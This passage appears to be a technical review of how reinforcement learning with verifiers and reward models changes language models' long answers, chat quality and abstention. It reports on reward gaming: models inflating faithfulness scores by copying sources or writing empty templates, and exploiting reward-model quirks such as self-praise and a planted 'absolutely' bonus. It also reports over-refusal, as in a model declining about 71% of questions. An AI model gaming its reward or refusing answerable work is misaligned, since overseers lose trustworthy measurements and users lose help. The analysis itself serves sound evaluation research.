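Comparing pairs of answers gives a more direct measure. The judge sees the question, any source passages and one answer from each model, then picks the answer that serves the reader better. Judges tend to favour longer answers. They also tend to favour a particular position on the page, so Pham and colleagues run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. Otherwise the pair counts as a tie, worth half a win.

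They also tested the judge before using it, with pairs built only from the starting model's answers. In some pairs, both answers had the same content, but one copied the source and the other used the model's own words. In others, one answer contained a repeated sentence or a planted error. With the instructions they chose, the judge preferred the copied version 47.2% of the time, close to the ideal of 50%. It preferred the answer with the repeated sentence 15.5% of the time and the error-free answer 99.3% of the time. They fixed these instructions before judging any trained model, so they could not adjust the wording to favour a result.

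### Correcting win rates for length and style

A simple correction for length fits a logistic curve to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\Delta)}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the trained model's word count minus the other model's, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting $\Delta=0$ gives the estimated win rate at equal length. Style control, an option in the Arena-Hard benchmark, also corrects for formatting such as headings and lists.

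Correcting for response length can change a conclusion. Two models that Yin and colleagues trained had nearly equal raw win rates on AlpacaEval, 68.8% and 68.1%, but their length-controlled win rates were 61.2% and 54.0%. The model whose rate fell more had the shorter median response, so the correction does not simply subtract a fixed amount per word.

Length control can hide the damage when a model has become too brief. Pham and colleagues compared two models trained from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, one declined about 71% of the questions and averaged 47 words per answer. The other declined about 1% and averaged 131 words. The second model's win rate against the first was 72.2% before length control but only 53.0% after it. Answers that are too short also lack content, so controlling for length removes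 part of the penalty for the missing content. A test for lost long-form writing should therefore report both win rates. If all the trained model's answers are fragments, there are no pairs of similar length to compare, and the length-controlled win rate is an extrapolation.

### Cheap diagnostics

None of these diagnostics needs a large judge, and most take seconds to run.

- Answer length is best reported as a mean, a median and the share of responses that reach the token limit. On Arena-Hard, the mean response of Yin's starting model was 1,444 tokens, and 25.6% of responses hit the limit. After training on mathematics, the mean was 861 tokens, but the median had risen from 613 to 734. The model had mostly stopped producing runaway responses. A falling mean is therefore not proof of damage.
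- Refusal rate is the share of answers in which every sentence declines to answer, so a single hedge doesn't count. Refusing is correct when the source lacks the answer, as it did for 85.4% of the refusals by Pham's starting models. The rate on answerable questions is more informative.
- Copy share is the share of the answer's words that lie in a run of five or more words also found in the source. Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half its words do. Close paraphrases escape this test, and so does "Comedy clubs", which is too short to contain a five-word match. For fragments, check whether the entire answer occurs in the source.
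- Vacuous share measures sentences that tell the reader nothing new. The checker runs again with the question in place of the source. If the question alone supports "The song was released.", the sentence is vacuous. The share is taken over supported sentences that the model wrote itself, so it can look healthy when few such sentences remain. In one of Pham's runs it fell from 21.5% to 18.1% while 81% of answers had no original sentence at all.
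- Variety requires several samples per prompt at the same temperature. A simple measure is the number of distinct words two answers share, divided by the number that occur in either. Higher overlap than before training can mean that the model has settled on a template, although good answers to the same question should also share facts. Overlap between answers to different questions is stronger evidence. Random fragments would pass, because they vary a lot.

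### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks two models the same 100 questions, each with source passages and a reference answer containing five key points. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Measure | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences (faithfulness) | 438 of 500 (87.6%) | 115 of 120 (95.8%) |
| Words per answer | 80 | 19 |
| Key points covered | 300 of 500 (60%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |
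| Refusals | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Vacuous share | 34 of 340 (10%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Copied sentences | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |
| Support among copied sentences | 98 of 100 (98%) | 98 of 100 (98%) |
| Support among original sentences | 340 of 400 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

Faithfulness rose by 8 points. The drop in length could mean that the answers became more concise, but coverage rules that out, since more than half the key points the model used to convey are gone. Refusals and vacuous sentences barely moved, so they don't explain it. The share of copied sentences does. Pham and colleagues show that the faithfulness score can be written as

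$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the support rates of copied and original sentences. Here $s_c$ is 0.98 and $s_a$ is 0.85 for both models. Raising $\rho$ from 0.20 to 0.83 moves $R$ from 0.876 to 0.958, which is the entire gain. The model's own sentences are no more reliable than before, and it writes only 20 of them instead of 400.

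In a real run with this pattern, Pham's Qwen model raised its copy share from 38.8% to 72.8%. A tester who looked only for copying would have missed the problem in the Llama model with the "A film was made." template, which had a copy share of only 4.6%. Its vacuous share had risen from 25.8% to 58.9%, and it included just 0.5% of the reference answers.

### Why a second judge is needed

A single judge's preferences can produce a difference that readers wouldn't notice. With the same instructions, Pham's second judge preferred the copied version of an answer 62.9% of the time, and the first did so 47.2% of the time. If a trained model copies more, the second judge will overrate it. Both judges still ranked the training methods in the same order, which makes the ranking more credible than either judge's percentages.

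The gap between two models' scores can depend heavily on the judge. For two of Yin's models, the gap on AlpacaEval was 31.3 points with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge and 13.0 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Scores from different judges therefore aren't comparable.

If a judge or checker supplied any of the training reward, the final test should use a different one, because the model may have learned the first one's quirks. Chen and colleagues used a small Llama model to judge relevance in training and GPT-4o in the final evaluation. Two language models can still share a bias, such as one toward longer text, so people still need to read the outputs themselves.

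### What counts as a real difference

With 300 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/300}$, or about 2.9 points, so the 95% interval extends nearly 6 points either way. For other measures, a paired bootstrap gives the interval. It draws prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between the two models on that sample and repeats this about 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the result.

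The bootstrap does not cover variation between training runs. Pham and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed. On ExpertQA, the error rate among the model's original sentences was 8.7% before training and 6.5%, 8.6% and 7.9% after. Someone who trained the model only once could have reported a 25% reduction or no effect, depending on the seed. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of their runs, most benchmark scores changed by no more than 2.1 points, but one changed by 4.

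A modest difference should appear in at least two or three training runs and exceed the spread between them before it counts as evidence of damage. A single run can support a claim of damage only if the change is very large, like the 41-point drop in quality after plain GRPO. Choosing one or two main measures in advance also helps, because seven measures at five checkpoints make 35 comparisons, and with 95% intervals one or two would look significant by chance.

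For routine monitoring, Pham and colleagues flag a result when copy share, vacuous share or refusal rate rises by more than 3 points, or when length falls below 85% of the starting model's. These limits are a matter of judgement. Widening the margin from 3 points to 10 reduced the number of flagged results for their three comparison methods from 55 of 60 to 29.

### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
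|---|---|---|
| Short answers and low coverage with every system prompt | A habit of stopping after the bare answer | Ask for three full sentences |
| Short answers only with the training prompt | The prompt's instruction to be concise | Give the starting model the same prompt |
| Faithfulness and copy share both rise | Copying from the source | Score and count only original sentences |
| Faithfulness near 100%, low copy share, very low inclusion | An empty template | Measure vacuous share and list the most frequent sentences |
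| More supported claims but a lower win rate | True statements that don't answer the question | Judge relevance separately |
| Refusals rise | Excess caution, or sources that lack the answer | Measure refusals on answerable questions |
| Raw win rate falls but the length-controlled rate doesn't | Lost content, or a judge that likes length | Compare coverage of the reference answers |
| Mean length falls but the median doesn't | Fewer runaway responses | Compare the shares that hit the token limit |

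## Whether rewards for checkable answers improve open-ended responses

Training a model on mathematics problems with a verifier that checks only the final number or expression can improve its responses to open-ended requests. The gain is large for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants, but it can be close to zero for instruction-tuned models. Training on open-ended requests with a reward model improves open-ended responses much more for both kinds of model.

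### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Comparisons between verifiers and reward models usually change two things at once, because the verifier runs use mathematics problems and the reward-model runs use chat requests. Yin and colleagues separated the two. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, they gave each run 5,000 prompts from one of three pools or from a mixture:

- The maths pool has competition problems with reference answers.
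- The web pool has questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering, also with reference answers.
- The chat pool has open-ended requests without reference answers, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of them concern mathematics or statistics.

For the maths and web pools, the reward came either from a verifier or from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored the whole response. Runs on the chat pool could use only the reward model. All runs used PPO with no KL penalty, made 15 passes through the prompts and capped responses at 3,072 tokens.

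Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval with 805 requests and Arena-Hard with 500, measured open-ended responses. In both, a judging model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compared each response with one from an older version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures in this section are length-controlled win rates. Median response length on AlpacaEval ranged from 400 to 729 tokens, or several paragraphs. The table also includes two tests with checkable results, MATH500 for mathematics and HumanEval for programming.

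| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
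| General-Reasoner-4B (230,000 web questions) | Verifier | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |

The mathematics scores differ little between training runs, while the AlpacaEval scores range from 29.9% to 61.2%. The chat run used no reference answers but scored within a point of the maths-verifier run on MATH500. It fell behind only on the hardest competition problems, where it scored 11.7% against 14.3%.

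The prompts account for most of that 31-point gap. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same maths problems added 4.4 points, and then replacing the maths problems with chat requests added another 26.9. On web questions, switching from the verifier to the reward model added 12.7 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when responses can differ in something besides the final answer, and responses to competition problems can differ little in other ways.

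The paper's conclusion that open-ended gains require a reward model is too strong. The maths-verifier run gained 25.6 points on AlpacaEval, a little under half of the chat run's gain, and 37.7 points on Arena-Hard, about 70% of the chat run's gain. The table does support the conclusion that verifier training levels off early. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model whose developers used the same web verifier and 46 times as many prompts, has about the same open-ended scores as the maths-verifier run.

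The AlpacaEval score rose with the number of chat requests, from 34.8% with 1,000 to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000. Larger pools also meant more updates, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra data from that of longer training. But the run with 1,000 requests beat the maths-verifier run despite having only a quarter as many updates.

Length doesn't explain these results. The two verifier runs shortened the median AlpacaEval response from 668 tokens to between 434 and 440, yet the win rate rose. The chat run lengthened it to 729 tokens, but correcting the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting reduced its lead over the maths-verifier run only from 15.2 points to 14.2. The choice of reward model matters somewhat more. With two smaller reward models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, the chat run's AlpacaEval score dropped to about 54%, still far above any verifier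 run.

Yin and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to judge three of the trained models again.

| Run | AlpacaEval, Qwen2 judge | AlpacaEval, Gemini judge | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 judge | Arena-Hard, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web, verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

Gemini gave much lower scores but also ranked the chat run best. It did not judge the starting model, so the finding that verifier training improved on that model depends on a single judge.

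### Why a maths reward can improve chat

A base model has some faults that almost any training would fix. On Arena-Hard, about a quarter of the starting model's responses ran on until they hit the token limit, and after maths training only 3.2% did. Suppose that every cut-off response lost its comparison. Then the starting model won about 36% of the comparisons in which it finished (26.5 divided by 0.744). If training had only taught it to stop, its overall score would have risen to about 34%. The actual score was 64.2%, so stopping accounts for roughly 8 of the 38 points gained, and most of the gain must come from better finished responses. (This is a rough estimate, since Arena-Hard gives extra weight to clear wins and losses.)

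The maths prompts may explain the rest. They ask the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and a user would see the whole response, including the working. After training, the median MATH500 response was between 433 and 557 tokens long, depending on the run. The verifier checks only the boxed answer, so the explanation around it is not penalised. Working through a problem also tends to make the answer right, so training reinforces several paragraphs of orderly explanation.

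In the plain-GRPO run from the CANOE experiments, by contrast, a full sentence in the answer field lost the reward. Both experiments used short reference answers, but only the other one rewarded long text. This difference would explain why the plain-GRPO model began to write fragments while the other model improved at open-ended requests. That explanation is an inference from two experiments that differ in many other ways, and a proper test would apply both rewards to the same model and questions.

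The maths-verifier run may have improved on AlpacaEval by learning how to respond, since it made most of its gain in the first five passes through the problems and added only 2.7 points in the next ten. Over those same ten passes, the chat run's score rose from 42.4% to 61.2%. The maths run's programming score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass, then rose to 81.1% after five. Yin and colleagues think the early scores mostly reflect how fast each run learns the response format.

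### Base models and instruction-tuned models

On this account, a base model gains because it has no chat behaviour to damage and a lot to learn about answering requests. An instruction-tuned model has already learned to answer requests, so it should gain little from a maths reward and may lose some of that ability. Yin and colleagues repeated some of their runs on Qwen3-8B-Base and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, so both predictions can be checked against the AlpacaEval scores in the table.

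| Starting model | Before training | Maths, verifier | Web, verifier | Maths, reward model | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3 | 29.9 | 35.1 | 34.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2 | 35.6 | 32.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 23.3 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 35.1 |

As predicted, the gains were smaller. Training with the maths verifier added 25.6 points to the weakest starting model, 21.4 to the next and 2.5 to the instruction-tuned Llama model. With 805 requests, the 95% interval around a score near 20% extends almost 3 points either way, so the Llama model's gain may be noise. Its Arena-Hard score was 26.0% before training, 27.2% after training on maths problems and 25.0% after training on web questions. There are only three models in this comparison, and the Llama model differs from the other two in family and size as well as in its earlier training.

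The predicted loss didn't happen, perhaps because the verifier runs changed the Llama model too little. Its MATH500 score rose by only 3.2 points after training on maths problems and fell by 1 point after training on web questions. But the training settings were strong enough to change the model, since the chat run used the same settings and raised its Arena-Hard score by 20 points.

Other instruction-tuned models have become much worse at open-ended responses, including the Llama model in the CANOE experiments and the Qwen model that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained on short-text medical questions. The version they trained on multiple-choice questions could still answer in other formats. A model that already writes well can therefore get worse, but this seems to depend on whether the reward penalises the text around the answer. This explanation doesn't account for AlphaMed, the other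 model trained on multiple-choice questions.

### Other maths-trained models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained one copy to imitate worked solutions that a larger Qwen model produced with its long reasoning mode on, and another to imitate solutions it produced with that mode off.

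One of the tests was IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions such as avoiding commas. Reinforcement learning barely changed the score, from 69.2% to 70.0%. The scores of both supervised models fell to about 42%.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model's wording much less than supervised fine-tuning did. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised fine-tuning without long reasoning. For one prompt asking for a resignation email, Huan and colleagues counted the tokens whose rank in the starting model's next-token predictions had shifted. They found 14 for the reinforcement-learning model and 158 for a supervised model. The 158 included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively" from the reasoning style that model had imitated.

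To summarise transfer in one number, they divide the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}=100\times\frac{G_{\text{non}}}{G_{\text{math}}},\qquad G_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}\Big(\frac{v_j}{u_j}-1\Big),$$

where $G_k$ is the average relative gain on group $k$, which has $n_k$ benchmarks, $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the scores on benchmark $j$ before and after training, and "non" stands for tasks that need little reasoning. The index was +29.3 for the reinforcement-learning model and −41.2 for the supervised model with long reasoning.

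The positive figure is less impressive than it looks, because almost 90% of it comes from CoQA, a test of short conversational answers. The CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, and the formula divides by the starting score, so the low start produces a huge relative gain. Without CoQA the index would be 4.6. None of the four tests in the group measures the quality of long text. IFEval can involve long responses, but it checks only whether they follow the instructions. The experiment is good evidence that maths training with GRPO left instruction following intact, but it provides little evidence about writing.

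In the CANOE experiments, GRPO caused the collapse and supervised fine-tuning did not, the opposite of Huan's result. The two results are compatible if collapse depends mainly on how much the training signal dictates wording. Huan's supervised models had to copy another model's words, while the reward in the GRPO run depended only on the final answer. In the CANOE experiments, the GRPO reward did restrict wording because it required an exact match.

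Yin and colleagues also found that imitation did little to improve chat. Their 4-billion-parameter model initially scored 4.3% on AlpacaEval. It scored 5.2% after supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 maths solutions, and 2.6% when fine-tuned on 5,000 chat conversations instead. So even training on chat conversations can fail to improve chat responses if the examples or the method are poor.

The most useful evidence on longer writing comes from *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025). They tested four maths-trained models on chat and on a creative-writing benchmark of 96 story chapters, and concluded that skills from verifier training do not generalise well. Only one of the four, SimpleRL-Zoo, learned purely by reinforcement learning. The others learned mainly by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. The paper compares SimpleRL-Zoo only with chat-trained models,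 but it also includes scores for SimpleRL-Zoo's base model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 39.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (maths, verifier) | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
| Chat, reward model, no reasoning | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 |
| Chat, reward model, with reasoning | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 |
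| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |

WildBench is a set of real user requests, with responses scored from −100 to 100. The other scores run from 0 to 100. The papers use different judges, so these AlpacaEval figures aren't comparable with Yin's.

Maths training raised every score, including creative writing by 14 points. On story chapters, SimpleRL-Zoo was about as good as the models that learned directly from chat requests and better than Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, but on WildBench it was clearly worse than all three. Like Yin's base-model runs, these results show that maths training with a verifier can make a base model much more useful without making it as good as a chat-trained one. Other researchers trained SimpleRL-Zoo with their own data and settings, so small differences in the table mean little.

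### Whether better reasoning leads to better answers

Maths training might also help open-ended responses by improving the model's reasoning. Li, Pang and Yu (2026) studied this in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, using a method they call cross-generation. One model writes the reasoning for a question, and a different model receives it as the start of its own response and writes only the final answer. If the quality of the reasoning determines the result, changing the reasoning model should affect the result more than changing the answering model.

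The experiment covered every pairing of three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on 200 hard problems from the MATH dataset, followed by the AlpacaEval win rate.

| Reasoning from | 1.7B answers | 4B answers | 8B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67.0 / 46.0 | 70.0 / 53.7 | 66.0 / 61.2 |
| 4B | 75.0 / 49.8 | 77.0 / 59.3 | 77.5 / 63.2 |
| 8B | 82.5 / 56.6 | 83.0 / 63.9 | 83.5 / 67.7 |

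In mathematics, scores depend almost entirely on the reasoning. Replacing the smallest model's reasoning with the largest model's added 15 points, averaged over the three answering models, while replacing the smallest answering model with the largest added less than 1. On AlpacaEval, better reasoning added 9 points on average and a better answering model added 13.

The 9-point gain from reasoning on general questions is sizeable, though Li and colleagues describe the effect as limited. In their own example, the largest model's reasoning raised the smallest model's win rate by 10.6 points, and having the largest model write the answer as well added 11.1 points. The paper calls the second gain "a much larger leap", but it is only 0.5 points larger than the first.

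The comparison also doesn't test the claim in the paper's title, because the three models differ in size and larger models are better at many things besides reasoning. A direct test, which the main experiments don't include, would take one model's reasoning on general questions before and after maths training and give both versions to the same answering model.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on general questions from ExpertQA, using GRPO and the reward model ArmoRM, then combined reasoning and answers from before and after training. They did the same for a separate run on mathematics problems with a verifier.

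| Reasoning | Answer | ExpertQA reward | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | 0.1842 | 55.00 |
| After training | Before training | 0.1849 | 62.60 |
| Before training | After training | 0.2148 | 62.45 |
| After training | After training | 0.2182 | 64.20 |

On ExpertQA, the new reasoning alone produced 2% of the gain in reward, and the new answers alone produced 90%. The model had learned to write answers that the reward model scored higher, without learning to reason more usefully. The pattern was weaker in other models. New reasoning raised the reward by 6.9% and new answers by 19.3% for Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct, compared with 11.4% and 15.8% for a small DeepSeek model.

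Li and colleagues' account of ExpertQA is convincing, but their figures don't support their claim that mathematics is different because reasoning accounts for most of the gain there. In mathematics, new reasoning with the old answering model added 7.60 points, and old reasoning with the new answering model added 7.45. Perhaps the trained model could correct or complete the old reasoning while writing its answer.

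They attribute this to shortcuts in general questions. A wrong step in a maths problem usually makes the answer wrong, so the model can't earn the reward reliably without sound reasoning. On a general question, it can earn more by improving the answer's style or structure without changing the reasoning that comes before it. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it against other explanations, such as a weak reward model.

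### Training the reasoning first

The remedy in the same paper is called START, for Separated Thinking And Response Training. It has two phases. In the first, the model writes reasoning and an answer as usual, and the reward model scores the answer, but only the reasoning tokens contribute to the update:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i M_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})\,\hat A\Big],\qquad M_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i \text{ is a reasoning token}\\ 0 & \text{if } s_i \text{ is an answer token.}\end{cases}$$

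Here $x$ is the prompt, $s_i$ is token $i$ of the response and $\hat A$ is the advantage. The idea is to remove the shortcut, so that the model can raise its reward only by writing reasoning that leads to better answers. The second phase removes the mask and trains everything together.

START's improvement over ordinary GRPO is probably real but modest. On ExpertQA, the final reward was 0.2201 with START and 0.2182 with ordinary GRPO, and START's answers won 59.2% of direct comparisons. The paper's percentages fit a test set of 157 questions, which would put the 95% interval for that win rate at roughly 52% to 67%. The win rate was 61.3% on UltraFeedback, the dataset from which Yin and colleagues drew their chat requests, and 65.3% on ExpertQA with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

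The reasoning itself changed more. After START, 90% of reasoning traces identified the user's needs and 92% planned the answer's structure, compared with 55% and 61% after ordinary GRPO. Paired with the untrained answering model on ExpertQA, this reasoning received a reward of 0.1876, compared with 0.1849 for reasoning from ordinary GRPO, and won 68.2% of direct comparisons with the GRPO baseline.

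The mask, which excludes answer tokens from the first phase's updates, doesn't isolate the reasoning as well as Li and colleagues claim. They write that the model is "physically unable" to gain reward by adjusting its answers during this phase. But the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, so an update based on reasoning tokens can change the answers too. Their test after the first phase shows that it did. New reasoning with old answers raised the reward by 0.0046, and old reasoning with new answers raised it by 0.0055, so the answers improved at least as much as the reasoning.

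The same leakage could help or harm the model's other writing in any training on checkable answers. Masking the tokens of a short answer would not guarantee that the other writing stays the same.

### Reasoning before chat answers

Bhaskar and colleagues take another route to better reasoning on open-ended requests. Their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), keeps the written reasoning that is typical of maths training and replaces the verifier with a reward model. It maximises

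$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(y,x)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the request, $z$ the reasoning, $y$ the response and $r$ the reward model. The score depends on the response alone, so the reasoning earns reward only through its effect on what the user reads.

In most of their runs, Bhaskar and colleagues trained the model in two stages. The model first imitated about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, each preceded by a plan or other reasoning. They then trained it with GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests, with eight responses to each. For every model that reasoned before responding, they trained a matching one without reasoning, so the effect of reasoning can be separated from that of the reward model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chat score averages WildBench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v2.

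| Stage | Reasoning | Chat | Creative writing | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No | 10.1 | 55.0 | 75.6 |
| After imitation | No | 18.5 | 78.5 | 70.8 |
| After imitation | Yes | 19.4 | 78.7 | 72.3 |
| After GRPO | No | 35.8 | 83.6 | 61.2 |
| After GRPO (RLMT) | Yes | 44.0 | 84.3 | 57.1 |

The chat score rose by 34 points with reasoning and by 26 without it, so imitation and the reward model produced about three quarters of the gain without reasoning. In creative writing, most of the improvement came from imitating Gemini, and reasoning added less than a point. Among the other models that began with imitation, reasoning raised the creative writing score by 3 to 5 points for two Qwen models and lowered it by 3 points for the one trained from the Llama base model.

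RLMT also lowered the IFEval score, by 18.5 points with reasoning and 14.4 without. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether a response followed a precise instruction such as avoiding commas. GRPO with a maths verifier left this score unchanged in Huan's experiment, although that model was larger and started as a base model. A reward for whole responses can thus improve chat and stories while making the model worse at following exact instructions, so a trainer who needs both should measure them separately.

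The quality of the reward model had a large effect. In runs that started from the Llama base model after imitation, the chat score with reasoning was 35.4 with the standard reward model and 14.8 with ArmoRM. With ArmoRM, the creative-writing score fell from 75.1 after imitation to 63.3 after GRPO. Li's experiments also used ArmoRM, so some of the stagnation in those experiments may come from a weak reward model rather than from the nature of general questions.

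The choice of training prompts also affected chat scores. The same model scored 35.4 after training on real user prompts, 32.2 with UltraFeedback, and 25.5 with a random mixture that included many maths problems and attempts to bypass safety rules. The lower score with the random mixture is consistent with Yin's finding that open-ended quality improves as the share of open-ended prompts rises. Both groups also tried deliberate mixtures of maths and chat.

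Reasoning may make a model quicker to exploit errors in the reward. Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, 96% of responses from the reasoning model contained it, compared with 19% from the model without reasoning. By step 100, both were at about 95%. In runs without this bonus, GRPO made responses about 170 words longer with or without reasoning. Self-praise, such as introducing an answer as comprehensive, became 22 percentage points more common with reasoning and 11 points more common without it. Closing lines that invite another request also increased more with reasoning. A judging model might score responses with these habits higher, so they could account for some of the measured chat gain.

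In a blind comparison on 50 WildBench requests, human readers preferred the reasoning model's response to its counterpart's 62% of the time. With so few requests, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 75%, so the result is consistent with the automatic scores but can't confirm them by itself.

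## Whether caution learned on short questions carries over to long answers

A model can write well and still state falsehoods, so truthfulness needs its own test. Researchers can make a model more truthful by rewarding abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know"), usually on short questions. The resulting caution reportedly carries over to long answers, but the main study behind this claim also trained on long answers. Declining a whole long-form request is also a poor form of caution, because the model could leave out only the doubtful claims.

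### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns $c$, a wrong one earns $w$ and an abstention earns $a$. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $pc+(1-p)w$ from answering, which is more than $a$ when

$$p>\frac{a-w}{c-w}.$$

If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being correct is above one half. Under exact match, wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, so this threshold drops to zero and guessing never lowers the expected reward.

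The table applies three rewards to an invented group of eight rollouts, of which two are correct, five are wrong and one is an abstention. The last three columns give the GRPO advantages.

| Reward (correct / wrong / abstain) | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0% | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 / 0 / 0.1 | 10% | +1.73 | −0.61 | −0.38 |
| 1 / −1 / 0 | 50% | +1.60 | −0.73 | +0.44 |

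This model's answers are right two times in seven, or 29% of the time. Only the last reward has a threshold above 29%, so only that one makes abstention more likely.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give a correct answer a reward of $1-\tau$, a wrong answer $-\tau$ and an abstention 0, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at any chosen $\tau$. They also point out that if every rollout in a group gives an answer, raising $\tau$ lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the change. A model that never abstains therefore can't learn to do so from the penalty alone. It needs a prompt or earlier training that produces some abstentions to reinforce.

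One experiment shows that caution can carry over to new questions without good judgement about when to use it. Researchers trained Qwen3-14B on questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and tested it on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. Before this training, the model answered 57% of the NQ-Open questions. After each of four variants of the training, it answered between 10% and 23%, but about half of those answers were wrong. At the thresholds tested, 65% and 85%, it would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Exact-match grading exaggerates the errors, however. A reviewer checked 62 responses marked wrong across both datasets and accepted 40 of them. A separate model that decided which answers to release did better on TriviaQA, but on NQ-Open it also scored lower than it would have by abstaining every time.

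### The hallucination tax

Ordinary training on checkable answers tends to make models decline fewer questions. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the four models declined between 0% and 16% of the questions in each of three unanswerable sets, although the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

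To repair this, Song, Shi and Zhao replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. The model earned a reward of 1 for declining to answer one of these. The table compares models trained without and with the replacements. SelfAware is a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. The last column gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

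| Model | Unanswerable maths declined (%) | SelfAware declined (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set.

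Song, Shi and Zhao conclude from the SelfAware scores that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The scores can't show this because the test contains only unanswerable questions, and a model that declined every factual question would score 100%.

The reward also encourages some refusals of solvable problems. A refusal earns 1 if the problem has no answer, and an attempt earns 1 if it is correct. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the problem seems more likely to be unanswerable than the model's attempt is to be correct, which can happen with hard but solvable problems. This may be why three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points on AMC 2023, one set of competition problems.

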